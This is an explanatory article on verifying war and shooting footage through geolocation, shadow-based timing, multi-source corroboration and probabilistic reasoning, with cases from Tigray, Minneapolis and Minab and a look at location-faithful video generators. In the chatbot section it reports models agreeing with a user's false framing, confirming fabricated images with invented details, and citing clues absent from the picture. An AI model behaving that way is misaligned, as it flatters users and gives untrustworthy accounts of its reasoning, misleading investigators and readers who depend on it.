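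On Telegram, many videos first appear on channels whose administrators are anonymous and post whatever their followers send. The administrator may not know who filmed a clip, or may have good reasons for refusing to say. The channel's name is weak evidence of who did. During the June 2025 strikes, Tuquero of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact found X accounts, one with a blue check mark, that used Iranian flags and names such as "Iran's Reply" but had no connection to the government or any credible source. Their posts, some with AI-generated images, drew hundreds of thousands of views or more.

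Rejecting every clip that a desk can't trace to a named person with an original file would keep out many fabrications, but also much of the footage from the places where filming is most dangerous. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper about evidence at the ICC, warns that courts which demand a perfect record of a file's origin risk excluding too much genuine material from conflicts. Such a rule would also favour governments. DW found that images of Iran's pro-government rallies were easier to authenticate than footage of the protests, because state media and international photo agencies had covered the rallies openly.

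## Establishing place and time

In early March 2021, five phone videos appeared online that showed men in uniform leading unarmed men to the edge of a cliff in northern Ethiopia, shooting some of them at close range and pushing bodies over. The Ethiopian army was then at war with the Tigray People's Liberation Front. A media outlet affiliated with the Front had published the videos first, so journalists could not simply trust the source. But the footage showed the cliff, the mountains behind it and the men's shadows, which investigators could compare with maps and the position of the sun without relying on the source.

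Two teams independently used geolocation, which means finding where someone took a picture by matching what it shows to maps, satellite images or other pictures. Amnesty International worked with CNN, and BBC Africa Eye worked with Bellingcat and the American outlet Newsy.

### Finding the cliff

An investigator begins by listing features in the footage that would still be there on another day. This excludes people, cars and the colour of a field. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17*, an account of a 19-month search, warns that a green field in a summer video looks different in pictures from autumn or winter. In the Ethiopian videos, the lasting features included a dirt road, a plateau, an escarpment with a distinctive profile and a cut in the ground that looked like a gully.

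The next step is to narrow the region. The first people to share the clips said they came from near Mahibere Dego, a small town in Tigray, which gave the teams a starting point and a claim to test. The area is full of escarpments, but Amnesty International's *How to Crack Complex Geolocation Challenges* (2021) explains how shadows ruled out many of them. The shadows were much longer than the men were tall, so the sun was low. Later clips showed dusk, so the investigators knew it was late afternoon rather than early morning. That meant the shadows ran roughly from southwest to northeast, which let the investigators work out compass directions in the footage. According to the BBC's *Evidence suggests Ethiopian military carried out massacre in Tigray*, the other team concluded that the escarpment ran north to south.

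Investigators then compare the relative positions of the features in the footage with those at each candidate site. Amnesty's team studied every escarpment near the town that fitted the general description and picked a likely spot. The BBC's team laid the ridgeline from the video over a topographic map of its own candidate and found they matched. A dry riverbed, a band of vegetation and the pattern of the trees also matched.

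Amnesty's investigators still had doubts, because Google Earth Pro made the mountains look flatter than they did in the footage. The program also places its viewer between about 2 and 10 metres above the ground, which is higher than most people hold a phone. So the team exported the terrain into Blender, a 3D modelling program, and laid a sharper satellite image over it. From the way objects moved in the footage, they reconstructed the camera's movement and estimated its focal length. Using these results, they placed a virtual camera where the gully lined up with the video, then checked whether features in other frames matched from the same position. A curved path, a patch of dense greenery and the outline of the mountains all matched.

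The gully's outline in the video only partly overlapped the gully on the model. Either the camera was misplaced or the terrain data were too coarse, and the model did seem to miss any detail smaller than about 65 to 85 metres. To find out, the team put model bushes on the dark patches in the satellite image, and these lined up with bushes in the footage. The improved match suggested that the real ground and Google's terrain data differed by about 2 metres in height. This was within the error of up to 5.6 metres that the investigators had assumed, based on a published study of elevation data for Africa. Without such a limit, an investigator could explain away any contradiction as bad data.

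The fifth video showed soldiers holding men captive at a different spot, which Amnesty's team located with less confidence. Its location was about 250 metres from the BBC's. Amnesty's investigators thought the slope at the BBC's location looked too steep, though they accepted that Google's elevation data might be unusually poor there. The discrepancy made no difference to whether the killings happened near Mahibere Dego, but it would matter to someone searching for graves.

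### Why the arrangement counts

One landmark is sometimes enough to establish where a video was filmed. The Verification Handbook describes a video of a tank driving past a mosque on a wide road in Tiji, a small town in Libya. Satellite images showed only one major road through the town, with one mosque on it. The same clues would have matched many streets in a large city like Cairo.

Each extra feature quickly shrinks the list of possible locations. If one street in 20 has a mosque, one in 50 has a water tower and one in 10 has a triangular traffic island, only about one street in 10,000 will have all three. This calculation holds only if the features are unrelated, and often they aren't. Housing estates repeat the same block, shop and playground many times, so matching all three may narrow the search no more than matching one.

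The features' relative positions provide a stricter test. ThatsMaths' *Image Processing Emerges from the Shadows* (2022) gives the example of a postcard from around 1905 that shows children on a pier in Dun Laoghaire, Ireland. A church spire in the picture lines up with a pillar of the bandstand, so the photographer must have stood somewhere on the line through both. A second spire lines up with a mooring bollard, which gives a second line. The two lines cross on the upper deck of the pier, where the camera was.

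An investigator can test a location with a third pair of aligned objects. If the location is right, the third line has to pass through the same point as the first two, which would happen in the wrong town only by luck. Clues found after the investigator has settled on a place are also especially valuable, because they played no part in choosing it. In Bellingcat's *Barsalogho Massacre* (2024), about an attack in Burkina Faso, investigators first placed a video 3.8 kilometres east of the town centre, then confirmed the location with a telephone pole that is visible only briefly.

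### Telling the time from a shadow

Chronolocation means finding when someone took a picture, using shadows, weather, damage, posters and similar clues. The shadow method starts with a right-angled triangle formed by an upright object, its shadow and the ray of sunlight that grazes the top of the object. The sun's elevation is its angle above the horizon, and

tan(elevation) = object height / shadow length

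If a pole 2 metres high casts a shadow of 3.46 metres, the ratio is 2 / 3.46 = 0.578, which means the sun is about 30 degrees above the horizon. Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder* guide points out that an investigator can measure both lengths in pixels, because only the ratio matters. But Bellingcat warns that the object and its shadow must both be at right angles to the camera, since a shadow that runs towards the viewer looks shorter than it is.

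To turn the elevation into a time, an investigator needs a second equation:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead at midday. It moves from 23.4 degrees south in December to 23.4 degrees north in June, and is zero at the equinoxes. The hour angle is how far the Earth turns between the time of the picture and solar noon, when the sun is highest. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour.

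Suppose the pole stands at latitude 35.7 degrees north, roughly that of Tehran, and the date is an equinox. The sun's declination is then zero. Since the sine of zero is 0 and its cosine is 1, the first product is 0 and the equation becomes sin(30°) = cos(35.7°) × cos(hour angle). The cosine of the hour angle is therefore 0.5 / 0.812 = 0.616, which gives an hour angle of 52 degrees. Dividing by 15 gives about 3 hours 28 minutes.

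The length of the shadow gives two possible times, because the sun is at 30 degrees once in the morning and once in the afternoon. Investigators can tell which is right from the shadow's direction. It points west-northwest 3 hours 28 minutes before solar noon, when the sun is in the east-southeast, and east-northeast the same interval after noon. Once investigators have located the scene, they can work out the direction by comparing the shadow with a kerb or wall that is visible in a satellite image. They then have to convert solar time to clock time. In Tehran at the March equinox, solar noon comes at about 12:12, so the two possible times are 08:44 and 15:40.

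Most investigators do the calculation with SunCalc, a website that shows the sun's position for any place, date and time. GIJN notes that it can also calculate the length of an object's shadow from the object's height. The result still depends on accurate measurements. If the shadow in the example is 10% longer than the investigator thinks, the estimated time will be off by about 12 minutes. Around midday the error is much larger, because the sun's height barely changes for an hour or more.

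When an object's height is unknown, investigators have to calculate it before they can use its shadow. DroneXL's *How to geolocate drone videos* (2022) follows an analyst who wanted to use a telegraph pole in a drone video as a sundial. In a satellite photo from 7 September 2019, the same pole cast a shadow of about 6.75 metres when the sun's elevation was 52.8 degrees. Multiplying 6.75 by the tangent of 52.8 degrees gives a height of about 8.9 metres, which the analyst could use to interpret the pole's shadow in the video.

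### Where the date comes from

All of this assumes the investigator already knows the date. In the same city, the same pole casts a shadow of the same length 4 hours 36 minutes from solar noon in late June and 43 minutes from solar noon in late December.

A shadow's length and direction together also give, in principle, the sun's declination, which narrows the date. In the Tehran example, a 5-degree error in the direction shifts the estimated date by about eight days either way, and the shift is far larger near the solstices, when the declination hardly changes. Most declinations also occur twice a year, so shadows in late March look like those in late September. Because the sun follows almost the same path every year, investigators cannot use shadows to tell 2019 from 2026. An old video with a new caption would pass this test if someone reposted it on the right day of the year.

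Investigators therefore have to date the footage by other means. A concert poster, snow on the ground or a half-built block of flats may narrow the date. If a wall is standing in one satellite image and in ruins in the next, a picture of the ruins must be later than the first image. In the Ethiopian case, local people supplied the month. A resident of Mahibere Dego told the BBC by phone that the army had taken away 73 men in January 2021, and a man from a neighbouring village, who said his brother had died in the massacre, also named January.

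Shadows are often most useful for checking a reported time. The attackers reportedly reached the trenches at Barsalogho at about 10 a.m., and the shadows in the footage were consistent with that, although Bellingcat could not determine an exact time. The method does not work for videos filmed at night or under heavy cloud.

### What a match is worth now

A location match was good evidence that a clip was genuine only while forgers had to make up the places they showed. Suppose 80 of every 100 genuine clips pass a location match, but only 2 of every 100 fabricated ones do. A match then multiplies the odds that a clip is genuine by 40. If forgers start from real photos and 60 of every 100 fabricated clips pass, a match multiplies those odds by only about 1.3.

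Image-to-video generation and inpainting can keep a real photo's shadows as well as its geography. If the photo was taken at 3:30 on a March afternoon, a careful calculation from the shadows in the fabricated video will give the same time and month. A forger who wants to fake an afternoon attack only has to choose an afternoon photo. But many forgers won't think of this, so it is still worth taking a few minutes to compare the shadows with the claimed time.

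In June 2025, Iranian state media circulated what looked like a recording of a CCTV screen, showing an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in northern Tehran. The strike was real and well documented. Online investigators matched the buildings, and one worked out the exact coordinates of two explosions, so several declared the video genuine. Specialists in AI detection disagreed, pointing to blurred patches that could be a sign of inpainting and to motorcycles and pedestrians that reacted oddly to the blast. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, staff at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, treat the dispute as unresolved. The coordinates could not settle it, because both sides agreed about the place. The Evin prison clip raised the same difficulty.

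In *Approaching Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation*, a summary of a November 2025 talk, Bellingcat researcher Fiorella argues that geolocation and chronolocation still work. Fiorella sees the problem as the growing amount of time investigators spend on AI-generated material that they can never verify. This is right about crude fabrications, which leave investigators searching in vain for streets that don't exist, but it is less reassuring about fabrications that match real places.

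### Generators that know the street

Until recently, camera movement gave investigators some help in spotting fabricated video. A generator that starts from a single photo has to invent whatever lies outside the frame, so when the camera turns, the video should soon show buildings that don't exist at that location. *CityRAG* (Chou, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) compares two video generators using a photo taken on Westminster Bridge in London. When the view turned left, Google's Veo made up the scenery, while the researchers' own system, also called CityRAG, produced Big Ben and the Houses of Parliament.

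CityRAG starts with a photo and a route that the user draws on a map. It retrieves Street View images from along the route and passes them to the video generator with the photo. The generator takes the buildings and roads from Street View, and the weather, cars and pedestrians from the photo. The researchers taught it the difference by training it on pairs of recordings of the same street from different times. The parked cars had changed between the two recordings but the buildings hadn't, so the generator could usefully copy only the buildings.

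The researchers tested CityRAG on 100 routes in ten cities, all on streets absent from its training data. They compared the fixed parts of each generated scene with real footage, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. CityRAG scored 0.61 and the best rival scored 0.37. The researchers had left London and São Paulo out of the training data entirely, but CityRAG's results there were about as good as in the other eight cities.

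A score of 0.61 still leaves plenty of errors to find. Chou and colleagues report that all the systems they tested, including their own, did poorly on measures that compare pictures pixel by pixel. In their survey of 20 users, a video could earn the top mark for fidelity despite "noticeable distortions". They didn't ask trained geolocators to look for mistakes, and someone who counts windows might well catch one. CityRAG's pictures are also small, and it ignores written instructions, so a forger can't add an explosion by typing a prompt. A forger could probably get round this by editing the first photo, since the system accepts AI-altered ones, such as the picture of Honolulu in the snow that the researchers gave it.

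*Grounding World Simulation Models in a Real-World Metropolis* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a South Korean model of Seoul that does take written instructions. It retrieves its references from 1.2 million street-view panoramas and generates drives of more than a kilometre along real streets. Users can change the scene as it goes, and in one published example a car catches fire. The model also worked in Busan and in Ann Arbor, Michigan, neither of which was in its training data. According to The Decoder's *Naver's Seoul World Model uses actual Street View data*, it outperformed six other recent models on visual quality and consistency over time.

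*X-World 1.6* (November 2026) describes a model that can take images of a specific location and generate synchronised video from seven camera views. It is meant for building virtual cities for simulated driving, but it would also help a forger when a verification desk asks for footage from a second angle.

Similar tools are reaching customers. In April 2026 Google introduced Maps Imagery Grounding, which generates images of a named American location from Street View. Google's *Three new ways to build with real-world imagery and AI* (2026) gives the example of an image of a spaceship hovering at the Washington Square Arch in New York, which the user can then animate with Veo. Google opened the tool only to selected customers and pitched it to film studios and advertisers. In May, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) announced that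 subscribers to Google's $200-a-month plan could explore generated worlds that begin at a real American location. These worlds would not have fooled a verification desk, because they had soft textures, unstable geometry and surreal transitions, according to The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View*.

The generators depend on much the same public imagery as the investigators, so location checks will probably stay useful longest where that imagery is outdated or sparse. Street View may be years old. If a bakery has since become a phone shop, or the council put up a fence last week, a video built from Street View is likely to show the bakery and no fence. A journalist who knows the street can check for such changes. Remote places should also be harder to fake convincingly from public images, although they are harder to verify too, as Amnesty's team found with the coarse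 terrain data for Tigray. Neither protection works against a forger who goes to the place and takes a new photo.

### Asking a chatbot where it is

Investigators can now ask a chatbot where a picture was taken. In 2025, WITNESS tested how this can go wrong, using pictures its staff generated or altered. They made a grainy night video labelled "CCTV – Gaza Border" that showed no real place, and ChatGPT suggested that it came from the Erez or Kerem Shalom crossing. When they generated a CCTV image of Times Square, both ChatGPT and Gemini confirmed it as genuine and listed the landmarks, including the Coca-Cola billboard.

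Another picture showed a shopping mall in Kut, Iraq, which had burned down in July 2025. WITNESS used AI to restore the building in the picture and added a timestamp of 10:45 a.m. on 15 October 2025. Gemini's answers described the shadows and street activity as consistent with that time. They included the fire only when the testers asked whether the photo showed the building as it looked now.

The wording of a question could also change the answer. Gemini correctly recognised a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv when the testers asked a neutral question. When they said they had read that it showed the Los Angeles fires, Gemini agreed and added supporting details. In another test, they added an Arabic street sign and military uniforms to a photo of flood rescues in Spain, and Gemini placed it in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake.

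These are individual examples rather than a measured error rate, and the models are now more than a year old. The examples also involve two different kinds of error. The chatbot got the place wrong in the Moroccan case, while in the Times Square case it named the place the picture resembled but was wrong about whether a camera had taken it. Better geographical knowledge should reduce the first kind of error but has no obvious effect on the second.

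AI models' geographical knowledge has improved. In early 2025, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* that many models placed Street View images with a median error of under 300 kilometres. The best recent figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026). Anthropic tested a range of models, including the five below, on 6,000 Flickr photos, giving them no location data, search or other tools.

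| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

For comparison, Anthropic cites a median error of 151 kilometres for the best players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess the location of Street View scenes. The players saw different pictures and could look around, so the comparison is rough. The Flickr photos have been public for years, so a model might have seen some of them in training, but Anthropic got similar results with photos from after the models were trained.

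Even the best model was off by more than a kilometre on three-quarters of the photos. An investigator who has to find the doorway in a video needs far more precision. But a suggestion within 37 kilometres is an excellent start when the investigator would otherwise have to search a whole continent, and they can check it on a map as usual. Access to tools may make the suggestions more accurate, since Jay and colleagues found that tools cut the error by up to 30.6%.

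One of Anthropic's photos showed a pub in Cape Town called the Stag's Head. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both relied too heavily on this one landmark and fixed on a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5 noticed that the clues conflicted and answered Melbourne. A wrong location can also lead to a wrong date. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports that in 2025 tests, once a chatbot had the location wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong too.

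A chatbot's explanation of its answer is less dependable than the answer. In a test that Georgia Tech (2026) describes, the best model located pictures with 90% accuracy, against 96% for a team that included the reigning GeoGuessr world champion. The human experts recorded the clues behind each answer, such as the flat, wide signposts that are common in Spain but not in Portugal. The models' reasons were often vague, and some referred to things that weren't in the picture. James Hays, one of the researchers, suspects that a model recognises the country first and looks for supporting evidence afterwards. An investigator who publishes a location therefore has to find the matching features independently, because readers who check the chatbot's evidence may not find it in the picture.

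## Checking a recording against independent evidence

When a missile hits a town, people post about the noise, neighbours film the smoke, and within days a satellite may photograph the damage. Nick Waters of Bellingcat calls these traces the event's "digital ripple". For each reported attack in Ukraine, an investigator on his team collected as many images, videos and messages as possible and compared them with other reports. The Reuters Institute interviewed Waters in February 2023 and reported that he considered such a ripple very difficult to fake.

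Corroboration is evidence for a recording that does not depend on the recording itself. It would still work even if nobody could tell a good fake video from a real one. A forger might make one convincing clip of a bombing, but would also need the neighbours' clips, the messages and the holes in the roofs, and all of them would have to agree.

### Putting several recordings on one timeline

On 24 January 2026, federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse, on a street in Minneapolis. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached the agents with a handgun. Several bystanders had filmed the encounter, and a *New York Times* team led by Mark Scheffler reconstructed it from more than a dozen videos. Scheffler (2026) notes in *How We Determined That Minneapolis Videos Contradicted Federal Officials* that the first clip to go viral showed only part of what happened.

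To combine clips, investigators need a moment that several cameras recorded. Poynter (2026) describes how Amanda Anderson, a video journalist at the city's main newspaper, placed the footage on an editing timeline and lined up the spikes that the gunshots made in the audio. The gaps between the shots help confirm the match. An audio expert found a pause of just under a second after what appear to be the first four shots, according to a CNN report carried by the Californian station KION. Another audio analysis, reported by Good Morning America, counted ten shots in under five seconds. Any genuine recording of the whole shooting should have the same pattern.

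Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so a phone 100 metres away records each shot about 0.3 seconds late. The delay is nearly the same for every shot, so the gaps between shots barely change. A flash reaches all the cameras at almost the same moment, so investigators can use one to correct for the delay. If there is no bang or flash, they can match the recordings using a movement that two cameras caught, such as a car door closing.

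Once the clips share a timeline, investigators can use one to fill gaps in another. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Video shows agent disarming Pretti right before shots fired* (2026) describes a video in which the camera briefly points at the ground, while another clip shows an agent shoving a person in a brown jacket at that moment. A video from across the street shows an agent leaving the struggle with a gun just before the first shot. A woman in a pink jacket appears to be filming from the opposite side, and the footage from her position shows a different agent drawing a handgun behind Pretti. Comparing that footage with where she was standing is also a good test of its authenticity, because the two have to match.

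In the videos, Pretti holds a phone and does not appear to brandish a weapon. A preliminary government review did not mention him attacking officers, according to OPB's *Internal review contradicts White House narrative of Pretti's death* (2026). But four experts on police use of force told The Minnesota Star Tribune, for *Investigation of Alex Pretti shooting would rely on evidence beyond videos* (2026), that the footage could not settle whether the agents had acted lawfully. Settling that would require the agents' statements and evidence from the scene, which federal forces had left unsecured.

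More angles can also make a conclusion less certain. On 7 January, immigration agent Jonathan Ross had shot and killed Renee Good in her car in the same city. The Minnesota Star Tribune compared two recordings in *Bystander videos contradict Trump claim that Good ‘ran over’ ICE agent* (2026). Ross seems to step back as the car moves forward in the close-range recording, but the car appears to push him in the one from down the street. He stays on his feet in both, so neither supports President Trump's claim that Good ran him over. Three days after the shooting, with more footage available, the newspaper still could not say in *How a 40-second encounter led an ICE agent to shoot and kill* (2026) whether he stepped back, the car pushed him, or both.

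The journalists were just as careful about gaps between clips. They could follow Ross from one video to the next by his haircut, and they considered reporting that he had left the scene. But Poynter reports that they lost sight of him for a few frames, so they left that claim out.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a strike destroyed much of an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed at least 175 people, many of them children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. Nobody took responsibility, outside reporters could not reach the town, and Trump blamed Iran.

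The *New York Times* began with the timing of the strikes. According to *Analysis suggests school was hit amid U.S. strikes on Iranian naval base* (Browne and Boxerman, 2026), social media users first reported the strikes shortly after 11:30 a.m., and bystanders took photos and videos within an hour. One video showed several plumes of smoke rising from the area of the base and the school. A passing motorist filmed the entrance to the base, including the Guard's insignia. Browne told the Reuters Institute that he plots such items on a map and puts them in chronological order. In this case, doing so showed that the school and the base had been hit in the same initial wave.

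The *Times* then ordered a new picture from the satellite company Planet Labs. The picture, taken on 4 March, showed precise hits on the school and at least six buildings in the base. Four of the six were in ruins, and the other two had impact points in the centre of their roofs. This was strong evidence against the theory that a stray Iranian missile had hit the school, because one missile could not have done precise damage to so many buildings. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* likewise reports signs of at least seven explosions along a line of roughly 325 metres.

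On 8 March the semi-official Iranian agency Mehr published a video of a missile hitting the base. The *Times* matched a worn path and piles of debris in it to satellite images and identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only American forces were using in this war. As the camera turns right, smoke is already rising around the school. The Irish Times' *US Tomahawk hit naval base beside Iranian school, new video shows* (2026), a reprint of the *Times* report, takes the smoke as a sign that the school had been struck shortly before.

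Later in March, Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* used two more videos, both from Iran's foreign ministry, to show that the interval was probably longer. One shows at least ten missiles landing in 50 seconds, about 2.5 kilometres from the camera. Bellingcat traced sight lines through aligned objects, as in the Dun Laoghaire postcard, back to an electric substation where the camera had probably stood. The fourth explosion came from about 200 metres behind a water tower, in the area of the school. But another damaged building stood only 100 metres from the school, so Bellingcat could not tell which of the two buildings the missile had hit.

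The ministry's other video shows three Tomahawks hitting the base. The Mehr video shows one of these impacts from a different position, so investigators knew that the two cameras had recorded the same moment. Shadows indicate that the Mehr video was filmed between 13:30 and 14:30, and the substation video between 10:30 and 11:30. Shadows in a Telegram video of the smouldering school indicate that it was filmed around the earlier period. Bellingcat concluded that there had been at least two waves of strikes, at least an hour apart, and that the school was damaged in the earlier one.

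A preliminary US military inquiry also found American forces responsible, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a reprint of a *Times* report based on anonymous sources. Officers had prepared the target coordinates from outdated intelligence that labelled the school a military building. In mid-October the Pentagon still planned to hold back its report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

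### What one recording is worth, and what three are worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly footage supports the claim that an event happened:

likelihood ratio = P(footage if the event happened) / P(footage if it did not)

P stands for probability. Investigators multiply the odds they would have given before seeing the footage by this ratio to get the odds afterwards.

Suppose an explosion in a town has an 80% chance of producing a convincing video. When fabrication is difficult, the chance that such a video appears without an explosion might be 1%, so the video is 80 times as likely if the explosion happened as if it didn't (0.8 / 0.01). If generators make fabrication easy and the 1% rises to 20%, the video is only 4 times as likely (0.8 / 0.2).

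Three independent recordings restore most of what was lost. If each has a ratio of 4, their combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Multiplying is valid only if the recordings are independent. Someone who has fabricated one clip can make two more for a few dollars, and someone who really filmed an explosion may also post three clips of it. In both cases the second and third clips are almost certain once the first exists, so each of those two has a ratio of about 1 and the combined ratio stays at about 4.

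The table shows the effect on a report that an investigator initially thinks has a 20% chance of being true.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the event happened |
|---|---|---|
| One clip, fabrication difficult | 80 | 95% |
| One clip, fabrication cheap | 4 | 50% |
| Three independent clips, fabrication cheap | 64 | 94% |
| Three clips from one person, fabrication cheap | 4 | 50% |

A desk rarely knows for certain that its sources are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, without any explosion, one forger would have made all three clips and posted them from three accounts. The probability of seeing the clips without an explosion then rises from 0.008 to about 0.058, and the ratio drops from 64 to about 9. As long as there is a 5% chance that one forger would have made the whole set, the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.05 = 20, however many clips arrive. A desk with three clips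 therefore gains more from ruling out a common source than from finding a fourth clip whose origin is just as unclear.

### Working out whether sources are independent

Several organisations checked the Mehr video. NPR (2026) matched details such as the sign at the clinic entrance, and Q Radio carried a similar check by Sky News. Repeating the check made an analyst's mistake less likely, but the organisations all examined the same recording. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *When seeing is no longer believing* that, after the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital, newsrooms reached conflicting conclusions from the same bystander footage.

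The three videos of missiles landing in Minab are also less independent than they look. They show the attack from different positions, but the foreign ministry released two of them and a semi-official agency released the third. The video of the three Tomahawks had annotations, and some of its frames were in the wrong order. Bellingcat asked the ministry for a longer version and got no reply.

Anyone fabricating the bystander videos on 28 February would have had to guess which roofs satellite images would show as damaged four days later. Mehr published its video on 8 March, when the damage was already public knowledge, so a forger could have designed it to fit. The video is very probably genuine, but its match with the satellite images is weaker evidence than the match for the earlier footage.

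The best support often comes from people with opposing interests. In Minneapolis, CNN synchronised surveillance footage and bystander video of the Good shooting with a recording from the phone of Ross, the ICE agent, according to GoTranscript's *ICE Agent POV Video Rekindles Debate on Fatal Shooting*. The agent and the bystanders were unlikely to have fabricated footage together. In the Iranian case, the top American general showed a map at a news conference that had two target icons near Minab, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He had no reason to help Iran blame the United States. The military inquiry is even stronger evidence, because its investigators could examine targeting data that no newsroom had seen.

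### Evidence that no bystander recorded

Physical remains can identify a weapon but may not show where it landed. Iranian media released photos of missile fragments that they said came from the school. Bellingcat recognised parts of a Tomahawk but could not verify where they were found. Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* reports that the *Times* matched a contract number and compared the fragments with parts from earlier attacks in Yemen. American ships had fired dozens of Tomahawks into Iran since the war began, so real fragments could have come from another site. Official launch footage shows that American forces were using Tomahawks that day, as Q Radio notes, but not that any of those missiles hit the school.

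Witnesses can describe what cameras missed. Middle East Eye's *Iranian girls killed by ‘double-tap’ strikes on Minab school* reports accounts from two first responders and a bereaved parent that a second missile killed children who were sheltering at the school after the first. The two waves that Bellingcat identified don't confirm this, because the school is outside the frame of the video of the three Tomahawks. The witnesses may well be right, but their account needs separate support.

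Weather records and tracking data can quickly expose some false captions. A video of heavy rain is suspicious if every nearby weather station recorded a dry day. Airliners and large ships broadcast their positions, so investigators can check whether a particular ship was in port. But crews can switch off their transmitters or broadcast false positions, and military aircraft often don't appear in the data. A forger can also look up the weather and make the fake match it. These records are therefore more useful for catching careless fabrications than for confirming that a video is real.

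### Satellite images can be forged or unavailable

A satellite image is most useful when investigators get it directly from the company that took it. Images that circulate online need checking like any other picture. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the *Tehran Times* posted a before-and-after pair that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar, but DW traced it to the US base in Bahrain. The AI-generated "after" picture was probably the same forgery that BBC Verify exposed through its parked vehicles. Although the picture was fake, other satellite images showed that an Iranian attack had damaged the base.

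Even an image from a map service or a supplier may have been altered. On Yandex Maps, someone covered a Russian military site near St Petersburg with copied squares of forest. In 2013 a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists bought an aerial picture of a Dutch air base and found trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area. Strick recommends comparing images from different providers, which revealed the hidden buildings at the Russian site.

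That comparison became harder during the Iran war. Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026, according to Abu-Fadel. If the Minab strike had happened a few weeks later, the *Times* might not have been able to get the image that showed the pattern of damage. Open-source footage was already scarce. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* said far less of it comes out of Iran and Gaza than came out of Syria and Ukraine.

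The US government had also asked for satellite images to be blurred to protect its troops. According to *The Jerusalem Post*, the *Times* investigated Iranian strikes on nine American-linked sites using pictures that Iranian outlets had published, which it checked against video from the ground and blurred images from NASA. This was a reasonable workaround, but it made the investigation depend more on one side in the war, and some Iranian outlets were also circulating forgeries. A blurred image may confirm that a building burned, but not that a particular radar was destroyed.

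Satellite images have also become easier to forge. Abu-Fadel reports that in the summer of 2026 Google briefly added image generation to Google Earth that could produce fake satellite views, then withdrew it after criticism. Restrictions on genuine images make forgeries more effective because fewer people can get a real picture to compare them with.

### Can one forger supply every camera?

NPR judged the Mehr video authentic partly because AI videos of this war usually lacked details of specific places, apart from famous landmarks. That was a sensible observation about the fakes circulating in March 2026, but it is less reliable for predicting what a determined forger could do, now that generators such as CityRAG can reproduce real streets and X-World 1.6 can generate seven synchronised views of one scene.

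A forger who generates each clip separately will probably make geometric mistakes. Suppose two phones 60 metres apart film a van. At any moment, an investigator can draw a line from each phone towards the van, and the van must be where the lines cross. Any two lines on a flat map cross somewhere if they aren't parallel, so the crossing proves little unless something else, such as the edge of the road or a third camera, also fixes the van's position. The investigator then repeats the measurement as the van moves. At 50 kilometres an hour it covers nearly 14 metres a second, so if one clip runs a second late, the lines will cross in the wrong place.

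Heights provide another check. If two cameras filmed the same spark or falling brick, their sight lines to it should meet in three dimensions, to within the measurement error. Unrelated lines usually miss each other. The error can be large with phone footage, because the lens distorts the picture, the camera shakes and its exact position is uncertain. A small mismatch may therefore occur in genuine footage, and a crude forgery may pass if the investigator allows too much error.

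Geometric tests fail against a forger who builds the scene once as a 3D model and films it with several virtual cameras. The lines will then meet perfectly, because every view comes from the same model. Animators and game designers have worked this way for decades, and the forger could use AI to make the result look like phone video. The sound would take more care, because in a video filmed 2.5 kilometres from an explosion, the bang should arrive about seven seconds after the flash. But the forger can easily calculate that delay.

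One person can now easily produce many posts, photos and videos that agree with each other, so Waters's argument is weaker than it was in 2023 for those parts of a ripple. It is still strong for evidence that the forger does not control. To fake the Minab strike, a forger would have had to get destroyed buildings into a picture that the *Times* itself ordered from an American company, and get the US military to cooperate.

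### One recording and nothing else

Most events are much smaller than a missile strike. If a soldier shoots a prisoner on a rural road and one person films it from a window, there may be no crater for a satellite to photograph and no second camera. The witness may be in hiding. Geolocation could confirm where the road is, but a forger could have used a real photo of it.

The lack of other evidence counts against a clip only if a real event would probably have left some. Suppose investigators would find no second recording 5% of the time if an explosion in a busy city centre were real, and 80% of the time if it were fabricated. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.8, or about 0.06. Multiplying this by the clip's ratio of 4 gives 0.25, so the evidence as a whole counts against the explosion. For the rural shooting, the chance of finding nothing else might be 70% if it happened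 and 80% if it didn't. That gives a ratio of about 0.9, which leaves the clip's ratio of 4 almost unchanged.

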